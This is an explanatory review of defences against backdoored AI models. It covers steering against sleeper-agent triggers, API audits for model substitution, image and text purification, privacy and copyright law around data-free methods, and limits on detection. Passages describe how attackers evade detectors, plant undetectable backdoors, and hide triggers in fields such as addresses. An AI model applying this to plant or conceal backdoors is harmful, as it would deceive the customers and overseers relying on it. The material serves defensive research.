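In activation steering, the customer adds the same list of numbers to the model's activations each time the model runs, which pushes them in a chosen direction. The weights stay unchanged. In *Ghost Hunt* (November 2026), Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried to switch off the backdoors in 16 models with up to 8 billion parameters.

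They were concerned about "abliterated" models, which someone has altered so that they no longer refuse requests. More than 9,000 models on Hugging Face have this word in their names. All of them differ from the original models, so comparing the weights would not immediately show that someone had also added a backdoor.

The team took one direction from Anthropic's earlier work on probes, which are simple tests of a model's activations. In that work, a probe built from a few general questions could detect when a sleeper agent was about to misbehave. When the team steered the model along the same kind of direction, it worked no better than steering along random ones. Apparently, a direction that can be used to detect an active backdoor can't necessarily be used to turn it off.

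A direction calculated from the trigger worked better, but calculating it requires knowing the trigger, and a customer who knew the trigger could instead fine-tune the model to ignore it. No single push disabled the backdoor in every model in a family without breaking the models.

Harabor and colleagues also found that multiple-choice tests can miss the damage steering does to written answers. Such tests could also miss damage from other repairs. Lin, Yu and colleagues used MMLU, a multiple-choice test, to judge Locphylax's effect on general ability, whereas Iwahana and colleagues, like Li and Kim, also rated written answers.

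### What the customer has to supply

| Method | Knowledge of the attack | Data | Other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dummy backdoor | The attacker's goal | 200 examples of the bad behaviour and 200 of the correct response; for jailbreaks, also refusals of harmful requests | None |
| Locphylax | None | A clean subset of the task's training data | None |
| Li and Kim's method | None | Generic instructions with answers, including about 200 for the final fine-tuning | None, but the customer trains 12 copies of the suspect |
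| Lethe | None | 5% to 10% of the task's training data, known to be clean | A clean base model |
| ProtoPurify | None | None from the customer; the operator needs data to train the pairs | The base model, and pairs of clean and backdoored models |

Li and Kim's method is the most practical choice for a company that has downloaded a general-purpose assistant and has no specific suspicions about it. Public collections of instructions are easy to find, and the company does not need to know where the model came from. Training 12 copies is affordable for a model with 7 billion parameters but would be expensive for the largest open-weight models. Li and Kim tested nothing above 13 billion parameters, and their full repair worked less well on the larger model's refusal backdoors. ProtoPurify would spread the cost over many customers if someone ran it as a service and supported the right base model.

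## What can a customer do with API access alone?

A customer with only API access can test the answers it receives and clean the inputs it sends, but it cannot read or repair the model's weights. Researchers have built useful tests of whether a provider serves the model it advertises, but these tests cannot show that the advertised model is free of backdoors. Cleaning inputs removes most triggers from small benchmark images but reduces accuracy somewhat, and there is much less evidence that it works on text.

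### Service integrity

Zhou and colleagues use the term service integrity for a service that delivers what the customer pays for. It has two main conditions, which must hold for every request x:

D(S(x), M*(x)) ≤ ε

c(x) = π(τ(x))

M* is the model in the contract, and S is the system that actually answers. Each can answer the same request in many ways, and D measures how much the probabilities of those answers differ between M* and S. The tolerance ε allows for small numerical differences between processors. In the second condition, τ(x) is the number of tokens the service actually used, π is the published pricing rule, and c(x) is the bill.

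A provider breaks the first condition if it substitutes a cheaper model, or if it quantises the model (stores the weights with less precision) and this changes the answers by more than ε. It breaks the second condition if it overstates the number of tokens. Suppose a model costs $10 per million output tokens and returns a 300-token answer after 4,000 tokens of hidden reasoning. The customer pays 4.3 cents but can count only the tokens in the answer, which account for 0.3 cents.

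A backdoored model can meet both conditions. If Eve's contract with the IRS names a model that already contains her backdoor, and she serves exactly that model, D is zero.

### Model equality testing

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) checks the first condition with a two-sample test, which estimates whether two sets of samples come from the same source. The customer sends the same prompts several times to the API and to a trusted copy of the published weights. It measures the similarity of two answers by counting the positions where they have the same token or character, and then calculates

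distance = (average similarity of two reference answers) + (average similarity of two API answers) − 2 × (average similarity of one answer from each)

If both sets come from the same model, the three averages are about equal and the distance is close to zero. If the averages are instead 12, 14 and 9 matching positions, the distance is 12 + 14 − 2 × 9 = 8. To check whether chance could explain this, the customer repeatedly shuffles the answers between the two sets and counts how often the distance is at least 8.

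Gao and colleagues tried the test on altered versions of five open-weight models. Some were quantised, and others had a watermark, a statistical pattern that identifies machine-written text. With 25 prompts and an average of ten answers per prompt, the test's median power (its chance of detecting a real difference) was 77.4%. It was much less able to distinguish 16-bit weights from 32-bit ones.

In the summer of 2024 the team tested 31 endpoints, each a provider's version of one of four Llama models. Each audit cost less than $1. Eleven endpoints gave answers that differed from those of Meta's published weights, whether the weights were run at 32-bit or 16-bit precision. All of Perplexity's endpoints failed, and its version of Llama 3 8B was about as far from Meta's as GPT-3.5 Turbo is. Perplexity's answers were less varied than the reference answers, so a changed sampling setting could be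 the cause. Liang co-founded Together AI, one of the providers that passed every test, but the team did not share the research with any provider before publishing.

### Honest providers also change the answers

An honest provider may add its own instructions to each prompt or choose a different temperature, which controls how random the model's choice of tokens is. These changes can look like substitution. *KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared several tests on five models under six combinations of instructions, temperature and added documents. Model equality testing caught all 60 substitutions but also flagged 29 of 30 honest setups.

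A customer can reduce false alarms by treating a wider range of settings as honest, but this makes the test less sensitive. *API-TAIL* (2026), from TokenRhythm Technologies, measured how this affects the detection of partial substitution, in which the provider sends only some requests to a cheaper model. After calibration on 16 to 19 honest configurations, an adapted version of model equality testing had zero power to detect substitution when 10% of 200 requests went to the cheaper model.

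The rank-based test in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) did no better in that comparison. It needs only one API answer per prompt, so it is harder for a provider to recognise than an audit that sends the same question ten times. The customer generates reference answers on its own copy of the model, typically 100 per prompt according to *DiFR* (2025), and checks where the API's answer ranks among them. If the models match, all ranks are equally likely.

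API-TAIL's own test uses the fact that an honest change of settings shifts all the answers together, while partial substitution adds a few unusual ones. It gives each answer a score:

z = (surprisal − expected surprisal) / standard deviation

Surprisal is high when the claimed model assigns the text a low probability. If an answer has a surprisal of 62, and the model's own answers would average 50 with a standard deviation of 4, the answer's score is 3. The test first finds the temperature at which the scores average about zero. It then counts the answers that still score above 3 and raises an alarm if there are more than the honest configurations would normally produce.

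The test's false alarm rate never exceeded 6.9% on 26 honest endpoints. With 200 requests, it detected 10% substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. It failed most clearly when the substitute was an older Qwen model of the same size as the advertised one, running on its developer's own platform with default settings. In that case, it never detected 10% substitution, even with 400 requests. An audit costs less than 16 cents in API charges, but the customer also needs the claimed model's weights and a graphics card to run them.

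Rarer substitution takes more requests to detect. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) estimates the number as

m = ln(1/δ) / (r · q)

where r is the share of requests that go to the substitute, q is the chance that one of the substitute's answers reveals it, and δ is the chance of missing it altogether that the customer will accept. With r = 10%, q = 30% and δ = 5%, the customer needs about 100 requests. If only 1% of requests go to the substitute, it needs about 1,000.

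### Closed models

Claude, GPT and Gemini have no public weights, so a customer can't use them as a reference. A customer of the official API can compare today's answers with answers it saved earlier, but as Zhou and colleagues point out, this shows only whether the service has changed.

A customer who buys a closed model through a reseller can check it against the official API. KBF does this with questions at the edge of the model's knowledge, which the model answers the same way each time, sometimes wrongly, while other models often answer differently. Questions about common facts are less useful because most models know the answers, and questions about very obscure facts are less useful because a model's answers change between attempts.

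KBF prompts the official model for obscure numerical facts and keeps the questions about them that the model answers consistently under different settings. It repeats these questions to the official model to estimate an upper limit on how often the answers change. It then sends the same questions to the reseller and counts the mismatches. With 200 usable answers and a limit of 5%, 16 mismatches would be enough to flag the reseller, because an endpoint serving the official model would produce 16 or more less than 5% of the time.

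In the comparison with varied settings, KBF caught all 60 substitutions and flagged none of the 30 honest setups. An audit of GPT-6 Astra cost about $0.67, excluding the one-off cost of preparing the questions. Partial substitution was harder to detect. In simulations with two rounds of questions, KBF reached a 95% detection rate only when at least 15% to 55% of requests went to the substitute, depending on the pair of models.

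Fang and colleagues then audited resellers and flagged 7 of 28 endpoints on six platforms. Six of the flagged endpoints were advertised as serving Claude models. Seven platforms sold Claude Opus 4.6 at both a low and a higher price. The cheaper version failed on five of these platforms, while the more expensive version failed on one.

*Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found worse results at three "shadow APIs", unofficial services that resell closed models in countries where the official ones are unavailable. Eleven of the 24 endpoints failed a fingerprint test, which identifies a model from its typical answers. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.8% through the official API and about 37% through each of the three services. Zhang and colleagues chose popular services, so these figures may not apply to the other 14 services they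 identified.

Neither audit proves fraud. Zhang and colleagues treat a match with another model's fingerprint as evidence of substitution but not proof. A drop in accuracy could also come from an unstable service. Both audits rely on the official API serving the genuine model, so they could not detect if a developer quietly served its own customers a weaker one.

### Why a matching model can still have a backdoor

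All these tests compare the served model with a reference. If the reference has a backdoor, a provider that serves it unchanged will still pass. A customer can use Meta's published weights to test whether a provider is serving Meta's Llama, but this comparison can't reveal a backdoor in Llama itself.

The tests might catch a provider that adds a backdoor to somebody else's published model. Gao and colleagues detected fine-tuning more than half the time, even when they fine-tuned the model on code and tested it with Wikipedia passages. But Petrowitsch and colleagues found that an attacker could hide a backdoor from methods that compare outputs by training the model to keep its ordinary answers unchanged. A failed test is not evidence of a backdoor, since quantisation is a much more common explanation.

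### Searching for a backdoor with queries

Model X-ray, a detector from 2024, looks for backdoors in image classifiers using only the labels they return. The customer mixes three clean pictures in many proportions to produce a triangular grid of blends, with an original picture at each corner, and then has the model classify every blend. The three correct labels usually cover large areas around their corners in a clean model, but in a backdoored model these areas tend to shrink and the attacker's target class spreads into the space between them.

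This method is the black-box version of the search for a class that is unusually easy to reach. It needs clean pictures, and a 100 by 100 grid of blends would take 10,000 queries. It does not work for models that write free text. BAIT is an option for those models, but only if the API returns token probabilities.

For image generators, a black-box method called UFID makes small random changes to a prompt and compares the resulting pictures. If the prompt contains a trigger, the pictures may all show the attacker's image. *Backdoor Sentinel* tested UFID on five attacks and found an average ROC-AUC of 0.65, not much better than guessing. UFID did very well against an attack that always produces nearly the same picture, but poorly against attacks that change only part of the picture.

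*Backdoor Sentinel* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more accurate method that uses the provider's logs. At each step t, a diffusion model predicts the noise ε_t that it should remove. The method measures how much this prediction changes from one step to the next:

change(t) = the mean squared difference between ε_t and ε_{t−1}

The changes follow a regular pattern on ordinary prompts, but they can jump when a trigger steers the picture towards the attacker's target. The auditor uses 500 clean samples to calculate the mean μ_t and standard deviation σ_t of the normal change at each step, and flags a prompt if the change at any checked step exceeds μ_t + k_t · σ_t. The multiplier k_t ranges from 2.5 to 6 and is lowest at the steps where normal changes vary most.

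The method's average ROC-AUC over the same five attacks was 0.91, and its accuracy was 86%. But the customer needs more than API access, because the provider has to supply the noise logs and clean samples. The method suits an honest provider that has unknowingly downloaded a backdoored model, but a dishonest provider could falsify the logs. The method also checks one prompt at a time, so it can't detect the backdoor until somebody submits a prompt containing the trigger.

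### Cleaning images before sending them

ZIP, an image purification method by Shi and colleagues, damages the picture, for example by blurring it, to try to destroy any trigger. A diffusion model then restores the lost detail. SampDetox adds light noise to the whole picture and heavier noise to suspicious areas, then uses a diffusion model to remove the noise. The damage must be strong enough to destroy the trigger but mild enough to preserve the details that the classifier needs.

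BDFirewall, the defence of Li and colleagues, treats different kinds of trigger separately, in three stages:

1. **Pasted patches.** One network looks for areas that do not fit the rest of the picture, and a second fills them in. Both learn from clean pictures on which the defender has pasted random patches.
2. **Faint overlays.** Another network treats the real content of the picture as noise and tries to recover only the overlay. BDFirewall then subtracts its estimate of the overlay from the picture.
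3. **Nearly invisible changes.** BDFirewall adds a little noise to disrupt the trigger, and a diffusion model removes the noise in 20 steps.

Each stage matters. The ASR was 93% for the BadNets patch without the first stage, 53% for the Blended overlay without the second, and 86% for WaNet without the third. The order matters too, because adding noise first blurs the edges that reveal a patch and mixes overlays further into the picture.

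Across 11 attacks on CIFAR-10, BDFirewall lowered the average ASR from 97.5% to 2.5% and clean accuracy from 92.0% to 87.7%. The model correctly labelled 82.4% of the triggered pictures after they were cleaned. The defence sends no test queries to the model, but its networks need clean pictures that represent the task. In the main test, they were trained on CIFAR-10 itself. When they were trained on CIFAR-100 instead, clean accuracy fell to 82.4%, nearly 10 points below its original level, and the ASR rose by about one point.

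*SemPurify* (Yu, Meerza and colleagues, 2026) does not need pictures from the task. A general image-tagging model first describes a picture with words such as "clock", "church" and "cloudy", and with a list of numbers that records finer detail. SemPurify then blurs the picture, and an image generator restores it using the blurred version and both descriptions. In one example, a trigger made a classifier label a church as a dog, but the tags for the poisoned picture did not include "dog".

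The table shows averages over five attacks from the SemPurify experiments. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then accuracy on pictures with the trigger, then ASR, all in per cent. The last two can add up to more than 100 because some pictures really belong to the target class.

| Dataset | No cleaning | ZIP | SampDetox | SemPurify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 89.4 / 10.1 / 99.9 | 75.7 / 71.7 / 2.7 | 78.1 / 74.5 / 0.9 | 86.3 / 85.0 / 1.2 |
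| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 98.1 / 5.9 / 99.8 | 81.3 / 75.3 / 6.8 | 51.9 / 47.0 / 5.3 | 90.8 / 85.8 / 2.4 |
| Imagenette | 86.2 / 18.8 / 89.9 | 81.3 / 78.8 / 6.6 | 85.7 / 59.1 / 29.4 | 83.7 / 82.6 / 3.2 |

SemPurify lost less clean accuracy than ZIP on all three datasets and had a lower attack success rate. It took about half a second per image, compared with one second for ZIP and 12 for SampDetox. Yu and colleagues left BDFirewall out of the comparison because it needs clean data, so there is no direct test of whether it is better than SemPurify.

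Results from different papers are hard to compare. For the BadNets patch on CIFAR-10, Yu and colleagues report an ASR of 0.9% after ZIP, while Li and colleagues report 81.1%. The first team used a patch of 2 by 2 pixels and poisoned 5% of the training data, while the second used 3 by 3 pixels and 10%. Li and colleagues also argue that ZIP works only on small triggers. If the larger patch explains most of the gap, a low ASR in one experiment offers little assurance that ZIP will work against an unknown trigger.

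Cleaning also affects every picture the customer sends, though very few are likely to contain a trigger. BDFirewall lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 4.3 percentage points, which means 430 more errors in every 10,000 ordinary pictures. That may be acceptable for a door lock that recognises faces, where one successful attack is serious, but not for sorting holiday photographs. Cleaning is especially risky for a clinic, because an image generator that restores a blurred X-ray could remove a small tumour or add a false one. Neither BDFirewall's tests nor SemPurify's included medical images.

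### Cleaning text

Some filters for text triggers exist. ONION, from 2020, uses a small language model to find and delete words that make a sentence much less natural. This can remove a meaningless string, but an ordinary phrase such as "Current year: 2024" would probably pass. A customer could also add harmless text to the prompt, as Lethe does, although that step was designed to accompany a repair of the model.

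Many other text filters address different attacks. The survey by Zhou and colleagues covers 50 defences for language model services, none of which targets an attacker in the supply chain, such as someone who poisons the training data. The jailbreak defences it covers include filters that reject unnatural text or paraphrase the prompt, and SmoothLLM, which combines the answers to several randomly altered copies of a prompt.

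Paraphrasing could plausibly disrupt a trigger that relies on a fixed phrase or a Shakespearean style. It would not remove a trigger based on meaning, such as any mention of a particular politician, because a good paraphrase keeps the meaning. Paraphrasing could also damage a contract or a piece of code, where the exact wording matters.

Structured records are easier to clean than free text. The IRS could convert every address to one standard format before submitting a filing to the model, so that "133 E 64th St." and "133 East 64th Street" become the same text. This would disable Eve's address trick even if nobody at the IRS suspected it. She could still hide a signal in a field that has no standard form, such as the number of cents in a deduction.

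### Protections that need the provider's help

Stronger protections against a dishonest provider exist, but Zhou and colleagues found that customers cannot adopt any of the ten cryptographic and hardware mechanisms in their survey on their own. All ten require the provider to change how it runs the model. One runs the model in a sealed part of the processor that can prove to the customer what software it is running. On recent Nvidia chips, this slows most requests by less than 7%. Another, zkLLM, produces a mathematical proof that a given model computed the answer. Each proof takes up to 15 minutes for models with up to 13 billion parameters. The other eight are encryption protocols that hide the customer's data from the provider.

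Customers can use six of the survey's 20 defences against the provider on their own. Five of these disguise or withhold sensitive parts of the prompt, which protects privacy but does not check the model. The sixth is model equality testing. The survey omits the rank-based test, KBF and API-TAIL, which customers can also run on their own. None of these can verify a bill for hidden tokens.

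## Do data-free methods avoid the privacy and copyright problems?

Data-free methods do not require a supplier to share its dataset, but some of them recover part of that dataset from the model. A customer that reconstructs faces or extracts memorised text then has that material on its own machine. If the weights themselves contain personal data or copies of protected works, anyone who downloads the model has those too, whichever method they use.

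### What the methods reproduce

Methods that only read the weights or probe them with random numbers carry the least risk, because their outputs don't resemble training data such as a patient's X-ray or a page of a novel. CLP produces a list of channels to delete, DFBScanner produces a verdict on the model, and HTell produces a set of class probabilities.

Model inversion, which reconstructs inputs from the model, is riskier, and the risk depends on what a class represents. Reconstructing a stop sign doesn't invade anyone's privacy. A "pneumonia" class covers many patients, so a picture that scores highly for it will probably be a composite. If the training data included only four patients with a rare disease, the composite could look much more like one of them. In a face recogniser, each class is a single person, so searching for a convincing picture of the class means searching for that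 person's likeness. Chen and colleagues repaired their face recogniser with 20 pictures per class. A company that did the same for a door lock trained on 100 people would produce 2,000 portraits, though some might be poor likenesses.

Such a portrait can raise a privacy problem without a copyright one, because copyright protects a particular photograph, not the face in it. DHBE avoids most of the risk because the pictures it generates do not resemble the training data.

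Memory extraction can reproduce training text word for word. Microsoft's scanner mainly extracts examples from the later stages of training, which may include users' conversations with the supplier's product. The scanner keeps only short candidate triggers, so the customer can delete the rest of the extracted text within minutes. BAIT writes texts of up to 20 tokens, which may still be long enough for copyright to protect. In *Infopaq* (2009), the EU's Court of Justice held that an extract of 11 words can be protected if it expresses the author's own intellectual creation.

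### When is a model anonymous?

The GDPR does not apply to anonymous information, so it matters to a customer whether a model counts as anonymous. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, advised them in Opinion 28/2024 to decide this case by case for models trained on personal data (EDPB, 2024). A model is anonymous only if there is an insignificant likelihood that somebody could extract personal data about people in the training set directly from the model, or obtain such data through queries, intentionally or not. Regulators have to consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use to get the data.

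PSC Europe's *Processing personal data in AI models* says the assessment should cover attacks including model inversion and membership inference, which works out whether a particular person's record was in the training data. FRED and Microsoft's scanner were built for security, but they are close to the tests a regulator would want. If a customer recovers somebody's medical history with a published tool, the supplier will struggle to argue that the model is anonymous.

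The customer also has duties if the model retains personal data. According to Mondaq's *Data protection and training AI models*, a company that deploys such a model should assess whether the supplier developed it unlawfully. The company should check where the data came from and whether anyone has found an infringement in the development phase. Riskier deployments call for a more detailed assessment. The Warsaw clinic would have to do this for its lung classifier even if it never looked for a backdoor.

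The clinic would also be responsible for any personal data it reconstructed, because it would decide why and how to reconstruct it. The GDPR's recitals recognise network and information security as a legitimate interest, which helps justify processing ordinary personal data but is not enough for health data. However, a chest X-ray without a name may not be personal data for the clinic. In *EDPS v SRB* (2025), the Court of Justice held that pseudonymised data, which has had its direct identifiers removed, is not necessarily personal data for every recipient. It depends on whether the recipient can realistically identify the people concerned.

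### Munich: memorised lyrics are copies

GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters, sued OpenAI over nine German song lyrics that ChatGPT reproduced in response to simple prompts. On 11 November 2025 the Munich Regional Court largely ruled in GEMA's favour. The court found two acts of reproduction, one when the model memorised the lyrics and one when it delivered them to a user (Meese, 2025, *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI*). It held that the exception for text and data mining covered preparing the training data but not the training itself. The court reasoned that lyrics left in a finished model no longer serve text and data mining (Mondaq, *Munich court finds copyright infringement of song lyrics memorised by ChatGPT*).

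The order forbids OpenAI to store the lyrics on any infrastructure in Germany, according to HLC's *GEMA v. OpenAI*, which lists an appeal as pending at the Higher Regional Court. The order binds only OpenAI, but the court's reasoning would apply equally to a Hamburg company that had downloaded a model with the same lyrics in its weights. The law firm Härting warns in *GEMA wins against OpenAI* that rights holders can also seek injunctions and damages from companies that use such systems.

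OpenAI argued that users are responsible for what they make the model write. The court disagreed. In its view, simple prompts do not transfer liability to the user, as Thyagarajan reports in *ChatGPT output of song lyrics infringes copyright*. Running a memory extraction tool is quite different from typing a simple prompt, so this part of the ruling offers an auditor little protection.

The same court ruled against the music generator Suno on 31 July 2026. ntv's *KI-Musikfirma Suno darf bestimmte Songs nicht mehr nutzen* (2026) reports that the case involved hits such as "Mambo No. 5". According to The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026), the court compared the model to a JPEG or MP3 file, which also stores a work imperfectly. The court held that Suno had infringed copyright through memorisation in the model and, separately, by offering the model to the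 public. The second finding could matter to a model hub. It could also matter to a customer who repairs a model and then publishes it, because purification removes the backdoor but leaves most memorised text in the model.

### London: the model was not an infringing copy

A week before the first Munich ruling, the English High Court decided *Getty Images v Stability AI*. Getty, a picture agency, had dropped its claim about training because it had no evidence that Stability had trained its image generator, Stable Diffusion, in the UK. It argued instead that the model was an "infringing copy" that Stability had brought into the country. The judge accepted that an intangible thing such as a model can be an infringing copy, but held that something which contains no copy cannot be one. Stable Diffusion's weights never contained or stored Getty's photographs (Adde, 2026, *Getty Images v Stability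 AI*).

The two courts also had different evidence. In Munich the model output the lyrics almost intact, while in London Getty argued that it did not need to show that the weights included any reproduction, according to *Copyright infringement and AI insights from Stability AI v Getty* (Sookman, 2025). *Getty* is therefore a useful precedent for the buyer of an image classifier. A ResNet18 has about 11 million weights, or 44 megabytes at 32 bits each, while the CIFAR-10 training pictures take up about 154 megabytes uncompressed, though the model could still memorise a few of them. The ruling is less reassuring for someone who downloads a large language model that can reproduce song lyrics.

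Getty has appealed. A High Court judge gave permission because the point had "potentially far-reaching ramifications for AI models" (Tobitt, 2025). The Court of Appeal was due to hear the case in November 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*. If Getty wins, a model trained abroad on unlicensed works could be an infringing copy even if it has memorised nothing. Taylor Wessing (2026) points out that only the downloadable version of Stable Diffusion enters the UK, because the hosted version runs on servers elsewhere. The legal risk would then fall on customers who hold the weights, and only they can use most data-free methods.

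UK law gives customers a reason not to audit the models they acquire. A business infringes copyright by possessing an infringing copy only if it knows, or has reason to believe, that it has one. A customer who never inspects a model may have no reason to believe this, but one who scans it and finds three verses of a hit song does. Auditing could therefore leave a customer worse off.

### Will a higher court settle it?

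In *Like Company v Google*, the first case on generative AI at the EU's Court of Justice, a Hungarian publisher complains about the Gemini chatbot. Szpunar (2026) advised the judges on 3 November, in the non-binding *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, that the questions about training are inadmissible. The CJEU's *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026) explains that nothing shows Google trained Gemini on the publisher's articles, and that training is not an "online use" of them.

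Szpunar nevertheless took the provisional view that the mining exception usually permits training if the developer meets its conditions, according to the summary in *EuGH-Gutachten* (Cornelißen, 2026). This view is more favourable to developers than the Munich court's. But if the judges follow Szpunar's advice on admissibility, they will not rule on training in this case, and national courts may continue to disagree about whether a model can be a copy.

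US courts have not yet decided whether a model contains copies of what it memorised, although developers face more than a hundred copyright suits. Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic “Copies” in Generative AI Models*, expect courts to find a copy of a work only if extracting it is straightforward. Lemley has represented AI developers in several of the leading cases, but both writers call this result unsatisfying as policy. Under that test, improvements in auditing scanners like Microsoft's could make more models count as copies, because an extraction that now takes a specialist a month may become straightforward with a free tool.

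### May the customer inspect and repair the model?

A supplier's terms can forbid an audit that copyright and privacy law would allow. Three examples show how much they differ.

| Terms | Inspecting the model | Repairing it and keeping the result |
|---|---|---|
| Apache 2.0, the licence for Alibaba's Qwen3 models | No restriction | Allowed; anyone who shares the result must mark the changed files |
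| Meta's licence for Llama 4 (2025) | No general ban on reverse engineering | Allowed, and the customer owns its changes; a shared version must have a name beginning with "Llama" |
| OpenAI's services agreement for businesses (2025) | Bans model extraction and attempts to discover the service's underlying components, except where the law overrides this | Not possible, since the customer never receives the weights |

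Meta's licence for its multimodal Llama models, which include all the Llama 4 models, does not extend to companies based in the EU, so the Warsaw clinic could not rely on it to download or repair one. Meta's acceptable use policy also forbids removing safety measures. The dummy-backdoor method of Iwahana and colleagues temporarily removes a model's refusals before restoring them, and the policy has no obvious exception for this.

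OpenAI's ban probably does not cover methods such as model equality testing, which compares answers without trying to discover how the service works. BAIT is harder to distinguish from extraction because it searches token probabilities for memorised text.

Commissioned models usually come with a negotiated contract. If Eve's contract forbids reverse engineering, the IRS could have a problem, because US courts have enforced such clauses, as the Federal Circuit did in *Bowers v. Baystate* (2003). An EU tax authority would have a better argument. In *Top System* (2021), the Court of Justice held that the lawful purchaser of a computer program may decompile it to correct errors, even by disabling a function. A contract may regulate this right but not remove it. Disabling a backdoor sounds very similar, but no court has settled whether a file of weights is a "computer program", or whether a function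 that works as its maker intended is an "error".

### The case for reconstructing locally

Even with these uncertainties, reconstruction usually exposes far less than sharing the original data. To check its classifier with that data, the Warsaw clinic would need thousands of real X-rays from Lyon. With model inversion, it would generate a few hundred approximations on its own computer, use them for the repair and delete them. The hospital would not have to send any patient files abroad.

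Copyright exceptions may also cover a careful audit. EU law permits temporary copies that are a transient and essential part of a technical process, serve a lawful use and have no economic value of their own. An auditor whose scanner holds leaked text in memory only while it looks for a trigger has a good claim to this exception, but a customer who keeps extracted examples for fine-tuning does not. The scanner's search probably also counts as text and data mining, but the exception for that requires lawful access to the works, and it is undecided whether text leaked from a model meets this condition. Universities have a broader exception for scientific research, which contracts cannot override. In the United States, an auditor would have to rely on fair use, and it would help that a security check does not compete with the songs or books it turns up.

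| Method type | What it reproduces | Open legal question |
|---|---|---|
| Weight statistics and random probes | Nobody's data | Does the model file itself contain personal data or copies? |
| Editing the weights | A second version of the model, with most of what it memorised | May the customer publish the repaired version? |
| Model inversion | Typical pictures of a class, or likenesses where a class is one person | Is a likeness personal data if the customer cannot identify the person? |
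| Memory extraction | Training text, sometimes word for word | Do the exceptions for temporary copies, mining or fair use cover a security check? |

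## How far can a clean result be trusted?

An auditor can pass a backdoored model or flag a clean one. A customer who repairs a model can leave the backdoor in place without noticing. Good evidence about one of these risks is little help in judging the others.

### What a flag or a pass is worth

HTell, the detector for image classifiers, caught 99.03% of backdoored models in its main test and wrongly flagged 2.11% of clean ones. More than 90% of the models in that test had a backdoor, so almost every flag was correct. Most models on a public hub are probably clean, though nobody knows the real proportion. Suppose the hub scans 100,000 classifiers and one in 1,000 has a backdoor.

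| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoored | 99 | 1 | 100 |
| Clean | 2,108 | 97,792 | 99,900 |
| Total | 2,207 | 97,793 | 100,000 |

The share of flagged models that really have a backdoor is

99 / (99 + 2,108) ≈ 4.5%

so about 21 of every 22 flags are false alarms. If one model in ten had a backdoor, 84% of the flags would be correct.

The 2.11% false-alarm rate is an estimate based on nine false alarms among 426 clean models. The true rate could plausibly be between 1% and 4%, which would put the share of correct flags anywhere from about 9% down to 2%. If a second detector had the same error rates as HTell but its mistakes were unrelated, 69% of the models that both flagged would have a backdoor. But detectors that both examine the last layer probably make many of the same mistakes.

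A pass looks much more reassuring, because only about one in 100,000 of the passed models has a backdoor, compared with one in 1,000 before the scan. This assumes that attackers do not try to evade HTell. When Yu and colleagues froze the head during poisoning, the detection rate on CIFAR-10 fell to 10.7%. If every attacker did this, 89 of the 100 backdoored models would pass, and a pass would lower the risk only from one in 1,000 to about one in 1,100. The figures may also be wrong for classifiers built on pre-trained models, on which older data-free detectors mostly failed.

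### Thirteen clean models

The scanner that Microsoft announced in *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. If its true false positive rate is p, the chance that all 13 pass is (1 − p)¹³. The largest rate that the test cannot rule out with 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/13) ≈ 0.21

A scanner that wrongly flags 21% of clean models would still pass this test without a false alarm about one time in 20. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 1%, Microsoft would need to test 299 clean models without a false alarm.

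The detection rate is uncertain too. The scanner found 36 of 41 backdoored models, or 88%, but by the same standard the true rate could be as low as 76%. Both calculations assume that the tested models resemble the ones a customer will scan. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that the scanner has no formal guarantee.

False alarms from this scanner are at least easy to investigate, because it returns a suspected trigger that the customer can try, whereas HTell returns only the name of a class. Many other detectors have no reported false positive rate. Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024) observe in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* that almost all defences are tested only on backdoored models.

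### Could a better detector catch everything?

Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir proved in 2022 that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, an attacker can plant backdoors that no efficient test can find.

Pichler and colleagues found a different limit, which does not depend on cryptography. They treat detection as a statistical test in which someone trains a model on N examples, and there is a 50% chance that an attacker has replaced some of them with poisoned ones. The detector uses the model's weights and some clean examples to classify the training data as clean or poisoned. Random guessing would give an error rate of 50%.

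They then make the detector's job easier by giving it the whole training set and an exact description of the clean data. Even so, if the number of possible training examples is infinite, every detector has some combination of clean data and backdoor on which it can only guess. If there are K possible examples, a detector that keeps its error rate at or below α against every attack needs a training set of at least roughly

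N ≥ √(β · K · ln(1/(2α)))

Here β says how far poisoned and clean examples may overlap, from 0 for no overlap to 1 for no restriction.

The square root comes from how often random draws repeat. Suppose all K pictures are equally likely in clean data, and the attacker draws poisoned ones from a secret thousandth of them. A detector that isn't given this secret set can detect the poisoning only by checking whether some pictures repeat too often. Repeats are rare until the number of draws approaches the square root of the set's size.

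For an error rate of 10% and β = 0.001, the bound for CIFAR-10 is 10³⁶⁹⁷ training pictures, but the dataset has only 50,000. Adult, which has about 49,000 census records, would need at least a billion. Of the eight datasets in the calculation, only Iris, with measurements of 150 flowers, is large enough. The formula does not include the number of clean examples the customer holds, so collecting more of them would not help.

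The theorem applies to detectors that must work against every conceivable attack. Pichler and colleagues accept that detection can succeed in specific settings, and HTell's results are an example. But each detector relies on some assumption about the attack, and an attacker who knows that assumption can violate it. In a small demonstration, the researchers built a detector that checks one statistic of the training data, then designed a backdoor that leaves that statistic unchanged. The detector failed to detect the backdoor, although half of the 150 examples were poisoned.

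They also prove that detection is possible when K is small enough, but the condition is demanding. Records with three yes/no fields and a yes/no label allow only 16 different examples. Even so, if 10% of the data is poisoned, their formula needs about 74,000 training examples to guarantee an error rate of 10%. The detector also needs access to the training data, which a customer usually doesn't have.

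### Removing a backdoor without finding it

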